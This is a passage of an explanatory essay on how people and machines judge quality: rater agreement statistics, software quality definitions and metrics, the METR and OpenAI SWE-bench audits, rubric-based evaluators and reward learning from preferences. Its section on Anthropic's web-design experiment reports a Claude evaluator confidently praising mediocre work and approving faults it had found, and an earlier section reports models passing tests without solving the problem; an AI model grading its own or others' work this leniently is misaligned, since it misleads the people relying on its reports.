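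The 1.27 mixes stable taste with rater noise, and these data can't separate them because no reviewer scored the same paper twice. A reviewer with a considered dislike of the method and a reviewer who only skimmed the paper both add to it. The sentencing figures also mix the two. According to the National Academies slides, pattern noise is the largest of the three kinds, but researchers can only show this for a particular job if each person judges at least some items twice.

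Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers from the 2021 committees the other committee's reviews of papers the two had disagreed about. In 48% of the replies, the reviewer called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In another 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some cases one committee had missed a serious flaw that the other had found, such as an incorrect proof, so some of the disagreement came from mistakes and not from taste.

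### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. These are the results for NeurIPS in 2014:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees gave the same verdict on 22 + 101 = 123 papers, or 74%. Agreement can be high by chance when most papers are rejected. For example, two reviewers who each reject 95% of papers at random will agree about 90% of the time.

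Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the committees had picked 43 and 44 papers at random, they would both have accepted about 43 × 44 ÷ 166 = 11.4 papers and both have rejected about 123 × 122 ÷ 166 = 90.4. Luck would therefore have given them the same verdict on about 101.8 papers. They actually agreed on 123, which is 21.2 more than luck. Perfect agreement would have been 166 − 101.8 = 64.2 more than luck. Kappa is the first gain divided by the largest possible one, so it is 21.2 ÷ 64.2, or 0.33. In general,

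kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa for the 2021 experiment was about 0.34, almost the same as in 2014.

Kappa also depends on the mix of items. Two reviewers who each reach the right verdict nine times out of ten agree on 82% of papers, whatever the mix. If half the papers deserve acceptance, their kappa is 0.64. If only one in twenty does, it falls to 0.25, although the reviewers are just as accurate. A machine's kappa on one batch of code therefore can't be fairly compared with people's kappa on another.

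When raters give scores, researchers can measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. In Cortes and Lawrence's figures this is 1.28 out of 2.79, or 0.46. It rises to 0.50 if researchers first subtract each reviewer's general harshness or leniency. Both versions are in common use, so a reported figure means little unless researchers state whether they counted differences in harshness as disagreement.

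Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 2014 committees this also gives 0.33. Alpha is more useful in messier cases, because it works with any number of raters, even if they don't all judge every item. It can also count a four-star and a five-star rating as closer together than a one and a five. Alpha therefore suits the data behind many machine judges, where hundreds of people may each rate a few dozen items.

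### The human ceiling

If people disagree with each other, no machine can agree with all of them. A short calculation shows how close it could get.

Suppose that each code change has an underlying verdict, either "merge" or "decline," and that every maintainer reaches it with probability p, independently of the others. Two maintainers agree if both reach it, which has probability p², or if both miss it, which has probability (1 − p)². Their rate of agreement, A, is therefore

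A = p² + (1 − p)²

If maintainers do better than a coin toss, this gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2

If two maintainers agree on 81% of changes, then p, the chance that a maintainer gives the underlying verdict, is about 0.89. A perfect judge, which always gives the underlying verdict, would therefore agree with a single maintainer about 89% of the time, and this is the human ceiling. A machine that agreed with single maintainers 85% of the time would match them more often than they match each other.

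The assumptions rarely hold, though. Some changes are harder to judge than others. Suppose 62 of every hundred changes are obvious and the other 38 are such close calls that each maintainer might as well toss a coin. Two maintainers will agree on the 62 and on about half of the 38, which again makes 81. A perfect judge can't predict a coin toss either, so it also agrees with each maintainer on only 81. If the maintainers' slips are independent but some changes are harder than others, the ceiling is between 81% and 89%. The NeurIPS reviewers' remarks about borderline papers suggest that close calls are common.

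Stable differences in taste can produce the same 81%. Suppose half the maintainers prefer compact code, the other half prefer everything spelled out, and the two camps always give opposite verdicts on those 38 changes. Two maintainers picked at random will share a camp half the time, so on average they agree on 19 of the 38, plus the other 62, which makes 81. A judge that gives one verdict per change can't match maintainers more than 81% of the time on average, but one that tailors its verdicts to each maintainer's camp could reach 100%.

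| What causes the 81% agreement | How often a maintainer repeats their own verdict | Ceiling if the judge gives everyone the same verdict | Ceiling if the judge knows whose verdict it is predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone slips at random on 11% of changes | 81% | 89% | 89% |
| 38% of changes are coin tosses | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Two camps disagree on 38% of changes | 100% | 81% | 100% |

A researcher can't tell from the 81% alone which of these situations she is in. She could detect the camps by asking the same maintainers to judge some changes again, as Hodgson did with wine. To distinguish random slips from coin tosses, she would need several maintainers to judge each change, so she could see whether the disagreements fall on the same few changes.

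Shared bias is harder to detect because it doesn't cause any disagreement. Suppose every maintainer wrongly declines the same ten of a hundred changes because they are long, and makes no other mistakes. The maintainers always agree, so the formula gives p = 1. A machine that had learned the same bias would match them on all 100 changes, but a judge that was always right would match them on only 90.

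### Choosing the raters and the question

Using experts might make verdicts steadier, but it doesn't make them fully consistent. Experts notice defects that other people miss, as Priya did with the useless condition, so they should make fewer random slips. But the wine judges, underwriters and NeurIPS reviewers were all chosen for their expertise, and METR's maintainers, who knew their projects well, still declined some patches that those projects had merged.

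Experience helps most when people find out whether they were right. Kahneman told Frueh that experience always makes people more confident. Even underwriters, who never learn whether they set the right price, gain confidence by agreeing with their earlier decisions. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite research which found weather forecasters far more consistent than stockbrokers, perhaps because a forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained. Maintainers get some feedback when code they merged causes trouble, but they seldom learn what would have happened if they had merged the code they declined.

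Choosing experts also changes what the ratings measure. Experts may agree partly because they share the same training, as Bourdieu's work suggests, and a panel of chefs can only report what chefs think of a soup. If a canteen wants to know whether its customers will finish their bowls, it should ask the customers, even if they disagree more than the chefs would. Similarly, a machine that reaches the human ceiling for casual readers of code may still be a poor substitute for a maintainer.

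People are also usually more consistent when they compare two items than when they score each one separately. To give a wine 16 out of 20, a judge has to remember what a 16 tasted like an hour ago, and her standard may have changed since. With two glasses in front of her, she only has to say which is better. Comparison also removes the effect of some judges being stricter than others. If Priya takes a point off everything, her preference between the two functions stays the same.

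This helps more when the differences of level are large. In Cortes and Lawrence's data they made up only about 9% of the variation in scores, so removing them would have left most of the disagreement. Comparison doesn't remove differences in taste, and judges will still choose almost at random between two items of nearly equal quality. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside the 2021 experiment, researchers ranked papers they had written together, and co-authors disagreed about the papers' relative merits about a third of the time. Each may have favoured the paper they had worked on hardest, but they knew the work as well as anyone could and only had to rank it.

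A comparison also can't show whether either item is good enough. Priya may easily prefer one of two muddled functions, but before merging it she has to decide how much muddle is acceptable.

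## How can software quality be specified for a learning system?

Priya needs a standard before she can decide how much muddle is acceptable, and somebody must put that standard into a form a machine judge can apply. Software engineers have tried to specify quality with definitions, counts, tests and written criteria. Each captures part of what a maintainer means by good code, but somebody still has to judge the rest.

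### Definitions

The management scholar David Garvin (1984) distinguished five senses of "quality" in *What Does "Product Quality" Really Mean?*, and Barbara Kitchenham and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger (1996) applied them to software in *Software Quality: The Elusive Target*. Each sense suggests a different way to judge the postage fix.

| Sense of "quality" | What makes a product good | Applied to the postage fix |
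|---|---|---|
| Transcendent | People recognise its excellence but can't define it | Tom thinks it "feels solid" |
| Product | It has more of some measurable property | It has few branches and short functions |
| User | It suits the people who use it | Customers pay the right postage, or maintainers can edit it |
| Manufacturing | It conforms to its specification | It passes its tests and follows the style guide |
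| Value | It is worth what it costs | The repair justifies the hours of review and later upkeep |

The fix is good in the manufacturing sense because it passes every test. In the user sense, it is good if the users are the shop's customers but bad if they are next year's maintainers. A developer who tells a model to write "high-quality code" hasn't said which sense or which users they mean.

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010:2023 divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. Besides maintainability, they cover whether the product does what its users need, how fast it runs and what resources it uses, whether it works alongside other products, how easily people can interact with it, and how reliable, secure, adaptable and safe it is. According to a table in the identical Indian edition, *Systems and Software Engineering* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), maintainability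 is the only characteristic that affects only the people who maintain the software. This helps explain why Tom, who is thinking about customers' refunds, can overlook it.

The standard defines maintainability as how far "the intended maintainers" can modify a product "with effectiveness and efficiency," and divides it into five parts. Code is modular if changing one component doesn't affect the others, and reusable if other systems can use it too. It is analysable if people can work out what a change would affect or why something failed. It is modifiable if they can change it without adding defects, and testable if they can design a feasible test of whether it meets a requirement. Priya's main complaint about the postage fix is that she can't tell why the fourth condition is there, which is a problem with analysability.

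That gives her objection a name but doesn't settle whether to merge the fix. Somebody still has to decide who the intended maintainers are, which future changes matter, and how many hours count as efficient, because the definition doesn't specify them. The choice of maintainers matters because Tom, who has looked after the postage code for years, could change the function in an afternoon, whereas a newcomer might need two days. Even if Priya and Tom agreed that the fix scored poorly on maintainability, they would have to decide how much that mattered compared with the other eight characteristics, since the standard leaves those priorities to the context in which people use the software.

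A note to the definition also allows maintainability to be read either as a capability of the product or as the quality that maintainers experience when they work on it. Hume asked whether beauty belongs to the object or the mind, and the engineering standard permits either answer for maintainability.

The 2023 edition also changed its treatment of beauty. It replaced the 2011 edition's "user interface aesthetics" with "user engagement," meaning that a product's presentation is inviting and encourages people to keep using it. Harmonious colour is one of the examples. A company can measure engagement more easily than beauty, by counting how many people come back. But people also return to ugly websites when they need to, for example to pay their council tax.

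### Metrics

A program can more easily apply a definition that has been reduced to a count. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent routes through code. A function with no branches has one route, and each simple condition adds another, so the postage fix, with its six conditions, scores seven. Engineers also count lines of code and calculate Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of symbols in the code.

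The maintainability index combines these three measures into a number from 0 to 100, where a higher number is supposed to mean that code is easier to maintain. Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *PreMaQ*, use this version:

index = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) ÷ 171

Here V is the Halstead volume, C is the cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines and ln is the natural logarithm. Any result below zero counts as zero.

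Suppose the 150-line postage fix has a volume of 3,000. Its index is then about 27. A clean ten-line fix with a volume of 150 and one condition gets about 63, so the index puts the two versions in the order that Priya would. It does so mainly because one is much longer. Her particular complaints hardly affect it:

- Deleting the useless fourth condition reduces C by one, which raises the index by 0.13 of a point, plus a little for the deleted lines.
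- Renaming `flag` to `weight_in_kilos` changes nothing, because a variable counts the same whatever its name is.
- Squeezing the same code onto half as many lines raises the index by 6.6 points and makes the code harder to read.

Wakamatsu and colleagues had four language models of different sizes solve 2,695 Python tasks. On average, the smallest model's code passed 53% of the tests for a task and the largest model's passed 82%. But the average maintainability index fell from 71 for the smallest to 65 for the largest. The larger model may write messier code, or it may write the longer code that a hard problem needs where the smaller model writes something short and wrong. The index can't distinguish between these explanations. It also varies among solutions that pass the tests. When at least two of the models solved a task, the highest- and lowest-scoring correct solutions differed by 8.5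 points on average.

A metric is more convincing if it predicts what happens when people read the code. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, checked 121 metrics this way. Of these, 105 described the code, 11 described its documentation and five described the developer's own experience. The researchers showed 63 developers up to eight short pieces of code each and asked whether they understood them. Those who said yes answered three questions about what the code did. The researchers also timed the developers.

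None of the 121 metrics correlated significantly with whether developers thought they understood the code or with whether they actually did. The metrics included cyclomatic complexity and several readability scores, one of which Buse and Weimer had trained on people's ratings. Combinations of metrics did somewhat better, both in this study and in Trockman and colleagues' reanalysis of its earlier data, but Scalabrino and colleagues judged their own combinations too inaccurate for practical use.

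To explain why this happens, they give the example of four lines of code that fetch a website's cookies and attach them to a request. The lines are short and the names are sensible, so the code would score well on every readability metric. But a programmer who hasn't used that library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookies might return nothing or crash. Similarly, the same method in a phone app may be obvious to an Android developer but obscure to someone who has only written Java for servers. The difficulty depends partly on what the reader already knows, which a count of symbols in the code can't measure.

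With 444 evaluations, the study could have missed weak correlations. It also tested only snippets, so it doesn't show whether a metric can predict trouble across a whole system. But studies that do find a connection may not replicate. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated an experiment that had linked some features of code to how well people understood it. The replication used the same code with students in another country, and its data did not support the original findings.

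Metrics are still useful for flagging code that a person should probably review, such as a function with 60 branches. They are a poor substitute for that review and a worse target for training, since a model can raise its score by writing fewer lines without making the code any clearer.

### Tests

Tests avoid the difficulty of measuring readability because they check only what code does. The best-known collection for judging AI systems is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report or feature request and the project's code from that time, and must write a change without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the change passes the tests that the original code failed and doesn't break anything that worked before.

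In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would accept the changes that pass. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library; one from Sphinx, a documentation tool; and one from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The oldest model dated from mid-2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

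METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a machine had written a change. The maintainers worked in GitHub, where they normally review changes, and METR asked them to review as usual, with two exceptions. They had to do without the automatic checks that normally run on each change, although METR told them that the changes had passed tests. They also had to overlook any failure to add new tests, which favoured the AI models. For each change, they accepted it or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated how far it had come towards being ready to merge.

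Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR measured how often they would accept good human work under the same conditions. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR divided each model's score by this figure. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%, meaning that the model did half as well as the people whose changes the projects had merged. The automated test scores needed no adjustment because all the human changes passed the tests.

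The share of the models' attempts that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, or 24.2 points lower after the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass. The two gaps imply that, on average, a little under 60% of the models' attempts passed the tests, and that maintainers would have merged between a fifth and a quarter of all attempts, or about a third after the adjustment.

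The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some solved the problem but broke other code. Others didn't solve the problem at all, even though they had passed the tests. So the gap comes partly from bad style and partly from tests that didn't check enough. Compared with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus had many more changes whose only fault was code quality, because changes that would have failed the tests with the older model now passed them. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

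Everything else depends on the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes and could easily be ten points too high or too low. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work, so it may overstate how often models write good changes. Suppose maintainers accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. If they accept 34% of a model's changes, then about 41% of its changes are good, not the 50% that dividing gives.

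However, the maintainers did not think badly of the human changes they turned down. On average they rated the human work as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of it at 80% or higher. Much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. METR therefore also counted any change rated above 80% as a success, and the models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

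METR also gives several reasons for caution about the gap. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, since their own projects had merged them. The human changes were also small, averaging about 17 altered lines. The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show how much newer models have narrowed the gap. METR found that scores with maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it treats this as weak evidence because the result depends on which models it includes.

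OpenAI found many tests that were too strict, in contrast to the lenient ones METR found. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

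One problem, for example, is a request for a tool that draws diagrams of code to show the types of variables. The person who originally solved it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, though the description doesn't mention it. A model that solves the problem correctly but calls its helper `read_annotation` fails before the tests start.

Tests like this favour a model trained on the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some of the problems. In one case the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't specify. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had introduced this parameter in a later release. It passed, but an equally skilled contributor who didn't know about the later release would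 probably have failed.

These faults remained after human review. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations of AI models, reports that 93 developers had vetted the problems, with three people checking each one. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed." OpenAI's audit alone found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500.

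METR's own check seems to suggest the opposite. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. But METR's sample was small, and OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect the most bad tests. A model can also write a bad solution to a problem that has a bad test.

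OpenAI had recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The engineers found that some tests demanded unstated details, while others covered too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Insufficient coverage was the most common fault they identified, affecting 9.4% of all the tasks. A separate review by AI agents, supervised by a researcher, found this fault in only 4.1% of the tasks.

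In the pull requests that these tests came from, a maintainer could also read the code and judge its quality. Developers who use her tests to grade a model leave out that review.

### Written criteria

A rubric can put some of the maintainer's other concerns back. Written as a formula, its score is

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where each c is 1 if the code meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight of the criterion. A model judge decides the c's, and the person who writes the rubric chooses the w's. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used scores of this kind as the reward when they trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. They also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for one overall score, which leaves the weighing to the judge.

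The result can depend on the weights. Suppose Tom and Priya each rewrite the postage fix. Tom keeps all the postage rules in one function, but a newcomer would struggle to explain it. Priya's code is easy to explain but spreads the rules across three files.

| Criterion | Weight | Tom's version | Priya's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the right amount | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A newcomer could explain every condition | 3 | 0 | 1 |
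| Names describe what they hold | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All postage rules are in one place | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 | 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 |

Priya's version wins. But if the rubric's author thinks keeping the rules together matters more and raises that weight from 2 to 4, Tom's version gets 11 ÷ 14, or 0.79, and Priya's gets 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71, even though the judge's findings about the code haven't changed. Priya and Tom could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about the weights, so the rubric's author has to side with one of them before the machine reads any code.

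Adding up points also lets a version's strengths make up for faults that should disqualify it. A version that met the other three criteria but still charged double postage would score 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, though no maintainer would consider it more than half good. The author can prevent this by scoring any version that charges the wrong amount zero, or by setting a minimum for each criterion.

The formula can't supply the skill to apply "a newcomer could explain every condition." Rubric authors have to find a middle ground between vague criteria, which leave the judge almost as much to decide as the original question did, and precise ones such as "no more than three conditions," which are metrics again, with all the problems of metrics. An experiment with web design shows how much work that can take.

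### A rubric for web design

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an account of using written criteria to improve Claude's web pages. Left to itself, Claude tended to produce pages that worked but looked dull. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills*, from November 2025, attributes this to training data full of safe designs, and describes an earlier attempt to fix it with written advice, including a list of fonts to avoid. The pages improved. But Claude sometimes replaced the banned fonts with another common choice, Space Grotesk. (One of the sample prompts in the same article recommends Space Grotesk, which may not have helped.)

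The engineer's new system used two copies of Claude. A generator built each page, and an evaluator graded it by four criteria:

- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices, as opposed to templates and clichés such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: whether spacing, contrast and the sizes of headings are technically sound.
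- Functionality: whether people can find what they need and finish their tasks without guessing.

Design quality and originality got more weight because Claude already did well on craft and functionality. This makes sense for improving one particular model. But because the weights were based on Claude's weaknesses, they would be a strange way to compare human designers, some of whom are very original but design unreadable menus.

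The engineer then calibrated the evaluator by showing it example designs with detailed breakdowns of their scores. This was meant to match its verdicts to one person's preferences, the engineer's own, and to stop its scores from drifting between rounds. Sibley thought that people learn words like "graceful" from examples, with somebody to point things out, and calibrating the evaluator this way is closer to that than to giving it a rulebook.

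Each round began with a page from the generator. The evaluator opened it in a browser, clicked through it, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the page or started again with a different look. The engineer ran five to 15 rounds for each page, which took up to four hours. The scores generally rose and then levelled off.

Sometimes the generator discarded its design and started over. For the website of an imaginary Dutch art museum, it had produced a polished dark page by the ninth round, much as the engineer expected. In the tenth, it replaced that page with a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

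The evaluator's main weakness was leniency. The engineer found that Claude confidently praised its own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient towards work by language models, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

The most detailed account of the repair concerns a similar evaluator that the engineer built to check whole applications. At first it would find a fault, decide it didn't matter much, and approve the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that a careful person would have disagreed with, and rewrote the instructions to correct them. After several rounds its grading became reasonable, though it still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took several clicks to reach. Work also failed if it fell below the minimum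 for any criterion, so an attractive design could not make up for a broken button.

Someone had to notice each of those bad verdicts before the instructions could change. The finished criteria therefore contain a good deal of the engineer's judgement, added each time they disagreed with a verdict. Maintainers write style guides in much the same way, usually in response to disputes.

The wording of the criteria affected the designs in ways the engineer hadn't planned. Including the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the pages look more alike. The generator had also received the criteria, so every phrase served as an instruction about what to make as well as a standard for grading it. A rubric's author who adds such praise for emphasis may therefore get a whole series of pages that look like galleries.

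This also makes it hard to tell how much the evaluator contributed. Even before the evaluator gave any feedback, the first page in each run was noticeably better than what Claude produced without the criteria, so some of the improvement must have come from telling the generator what good design involves. Later rounds also gave the generator more time to work.

The engineer thought later versions were generally better overall, but regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. The generator tended to attempt more complicated designs as the rounds went on, and the evaluator's critique encouraged this. If the final page scores highest but the person whose taste the evaluator was supposed to copy prefers an earlier one, the evaluator has missed part of that taste. The account doesn't include a count of how often this happened.

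All of this comes from one engineer, who wrote the criteria, chose the examples, and judged the results while knowing which round each page came from. The experiment had no blind comparison like METR's. A fairer test would show several designers pages from the first, middle and last rounds, in random order and without the scores, and ask which they would rather put their names to. Until someone does that, the experiment is good evidence that a rubric can change what a model makes, but much weaker evidence that the evaluator can tell which pages are better.

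### Learning readability from examples

A developer who can't write down what makes code readable can collect examples of it and train a reward model on them. Until recently, most reward models for code had learned only to tell working programs from broken ones. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested more than 45 existing reward models and found that they had limited ability to judge anything except correctness. They then trained their own models, in several sizes, on more than 350,000 pairs of code samples. These models score code for correctness, speed, memory use, security, and a combined criterion of readability and maintainability. The user states in words which of the five to apply.

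To get so many pairs without hiring thousands of programmers, they collected changes from GitHub projects. When a project merges a change that makes a file more readable, the old and new versions form a pair, with the new version counted as better. The method also works for code that is hard to run on its own, a difficulty that is a serious obstacle when training with tests.

A merged change is decent evidence of preference, because somebody with authority over the project accepted it. But merged changes include only the improvements that somebody bothered to make. They also show a piece of code alongside its earlier draft, whereas a model in training produces several unrelated solutions to the same problem, like Tom's single function and Priya's three files. A reward model trained on these changes could be good at recognising a tidied-up draft but still struggle to choose between two finished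 designs.

Paul and colleagues measure how often a reward model prefers the right piece of code in a pair, using about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. Some pairs come from earlier collections, including changes that people had labelled, but others come from the same process of mining merged changes that supplied the training data. High accuracy on the mined pairs would show that the model has learned to predict which version a project kept. To find out whether the model could stand in for Priya, somebody would also have to give her pairs of new solutions and compare her choices with the model's scores.

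Many other researchers have tried to improve AI-written code in ways that tests don't measure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of such techniques, published up to October 2026. Some techniques add instructions about quality to the request. Others use a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, to list problems, then have the model revise the code. Others train the model further.

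Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality apart from the one they set out to improve. A study might report that its technique made code more secure without checking whether the code had become harder to read. Nearly three in ten of the reported improvements came with no information about whether the code still worked as well as before. In about another quarter, correctness stayed the same, fell or showed mixed results. Few studies reported how much their results varied between runs, or gave the competing methods the same amount of computing.

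That last omission matters a great deal. A technique that asks the model to revise its work seven times uses about eight times as much computing as a single attempt. The same computing could produce eight separate attempts, from which the best is kept. Kadam compared 66 prominent techniques with this simpler method. The comparison used one model, and the ranking that chose among the attempts relied heavily on a static analyser. Of the 66 techniques, 51 did better than a single attempt on the quality they were meant to improve. Compared with choosing the best of several attempts, 22 did worse and only one did clearly better, which is about as many as chance would produce among 66.

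In a separate comparison across four models, asking once for better-quality code increased the number of maintainability problems the analyser counted. Having the models revise their code in response to the analyser reduced that number, but a model judge gave the revised code lower marks for all four models.

Kadam also found that, across thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. This differs from what Wakamatsu and colleagues found with four smaller models. The difference may reflect real progress as well as different measures. Kadam's main results rely on analyser counts, complexity scores and the verdicts of model judges to measure maintainability. Kadam could therefore have missed a technique that produced exactly the code Priya wanted, with plain names and no useless conditions, if it did not change the counts.

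## How does a machine learn a standard from people's choices?

A reward model can learn something of Priya's standard from her choices, even if she hasn't written it down. Researchers showed this with simulated robots before they applied the method to writing and code.

### A backflip from 900 choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by having a person watch pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and choose the better one. They didn't write a formula to score backflips. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

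The robot practised, starting from random movements, while a person compared clips of its attempts. At the same time, a training program kept adjusting a reward model to fit the person's choices so far, and the model's scores served as the robot's reward. Early clips cannot have shown much of a backflip, so the person presumably chose whichever attempt came slightly closer.

It helped to keep collecting comparisons of new clips as the robot's behaviour changed. The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, so that the reward model learned only from early, clumsy play. For this test, they simulated the choices using a game's real score. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same rally over and over.

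OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the backflip took 900 bits of feedback, about as much information as 112 letters of plain text. So few choices were enough because the robot got its skill from practice and needed people only to tell it which attempts were better.

In the 2017 backflip experiment, the researchers made the choices themselves and judged the outcome by watching it. The experiment is good evidence that nobody needs to write a reward for a backflip, but it doesn't show that writing one is impossible. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) later used a reward that its researchers had written by hand. When they gave the 2017 method 350 choices, the robot managed only one backflip, though the aim was to do as many as possible in eight seconds.

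### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a choice between two clips isn't a score. Christiano and colleagues bridged the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

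P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win.

| Difference in score | Chance that the higher-scoring item wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The formula can also convert people's choices into a difference in score. If three people out of four choose A, the odds are 3 to 1, so the difference in score is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

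Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning until somebody describes what a score of 0 looks like.

To find the scores, a program starts with a guess and measures how badly it fits the choices that people made. The usual measure, called the loss, is

loss = −Σ ln P(chosen item beats rejected item)

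where Σ means adding up over all the choices. If the current scores gave a 73% chance to the choice somebody made, that choice adds 0.31 to the loss. If they gave it only 27%, it adds 1.31. The program then changes the scores in whatever direction lowers the total.

A small case can be fitted by hand. Suppose four maintainers compare Priya's rewrite of the postage fix, Tom's rewrite and the original 150-line version, two at a time. Three of the four prefer Priya's to Tom's, three prefer Tom's to the original, and three prefer Priya's to the original.

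The first two votes each imply a gap of 1.1. That would put Priya's version 2.2 above the original, so it should beat the original 90% of the time, but it got only 75% of the votes. No set of scores can match all three results exactly, and the best available is a compromise. Tom's version can sit at zero. Since the votes are symmetrical, Priya's is as far above it as the original is below it, which leaves one number to find:

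| Priya's version | Tom's version | Original | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 7.05 |
| 0.76 | 0 | −0.76 | 6.90 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −1.1 | 7.12 |

The loss is lowest at about 0.76. With these scores, Priya's version should beat Tom's 68% of the time and the original 82% of the time. The actual figure was 75% for both, so the first prediction is too low and the second too high. With four voters, this could easily be luck. It could also mean that whoever voted for the original values different qualities in code, which a single scale can't represent.

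A reward model is a neural network that takes an item as input and outputs a score, rather than storing a list of scores like this one. Training adjusts the network's internal settings to lower the same loss over thousands of pairs.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to allow for human error. The plain formula gives almost no chance of someone picking a far worse clip, but people sometimes press the wrong key. The researchers therefore assumed that one answer in ten was a random guess, which caps the predicted chance of choosing the better clip at 95%. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and threw out any pair that the person marked "can't tell."

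### From scores to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language. The researchers, at OpenAI, used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers started with a language model trained to imitate the writers' summaries.

The researchers hired labelers to compare two summaries of the same post. Before seeing the post, each labeler wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, because an ambiguous sentence is harder to notice once you know what it is supposed to say. Two labelers agreed on 72% of the training pairs they both judged. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one opinion per pair so that they could cover more pairs. They collected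 about 65,000 comparisons in all.

To make the reward model, the researchers took the model that wrote summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss.

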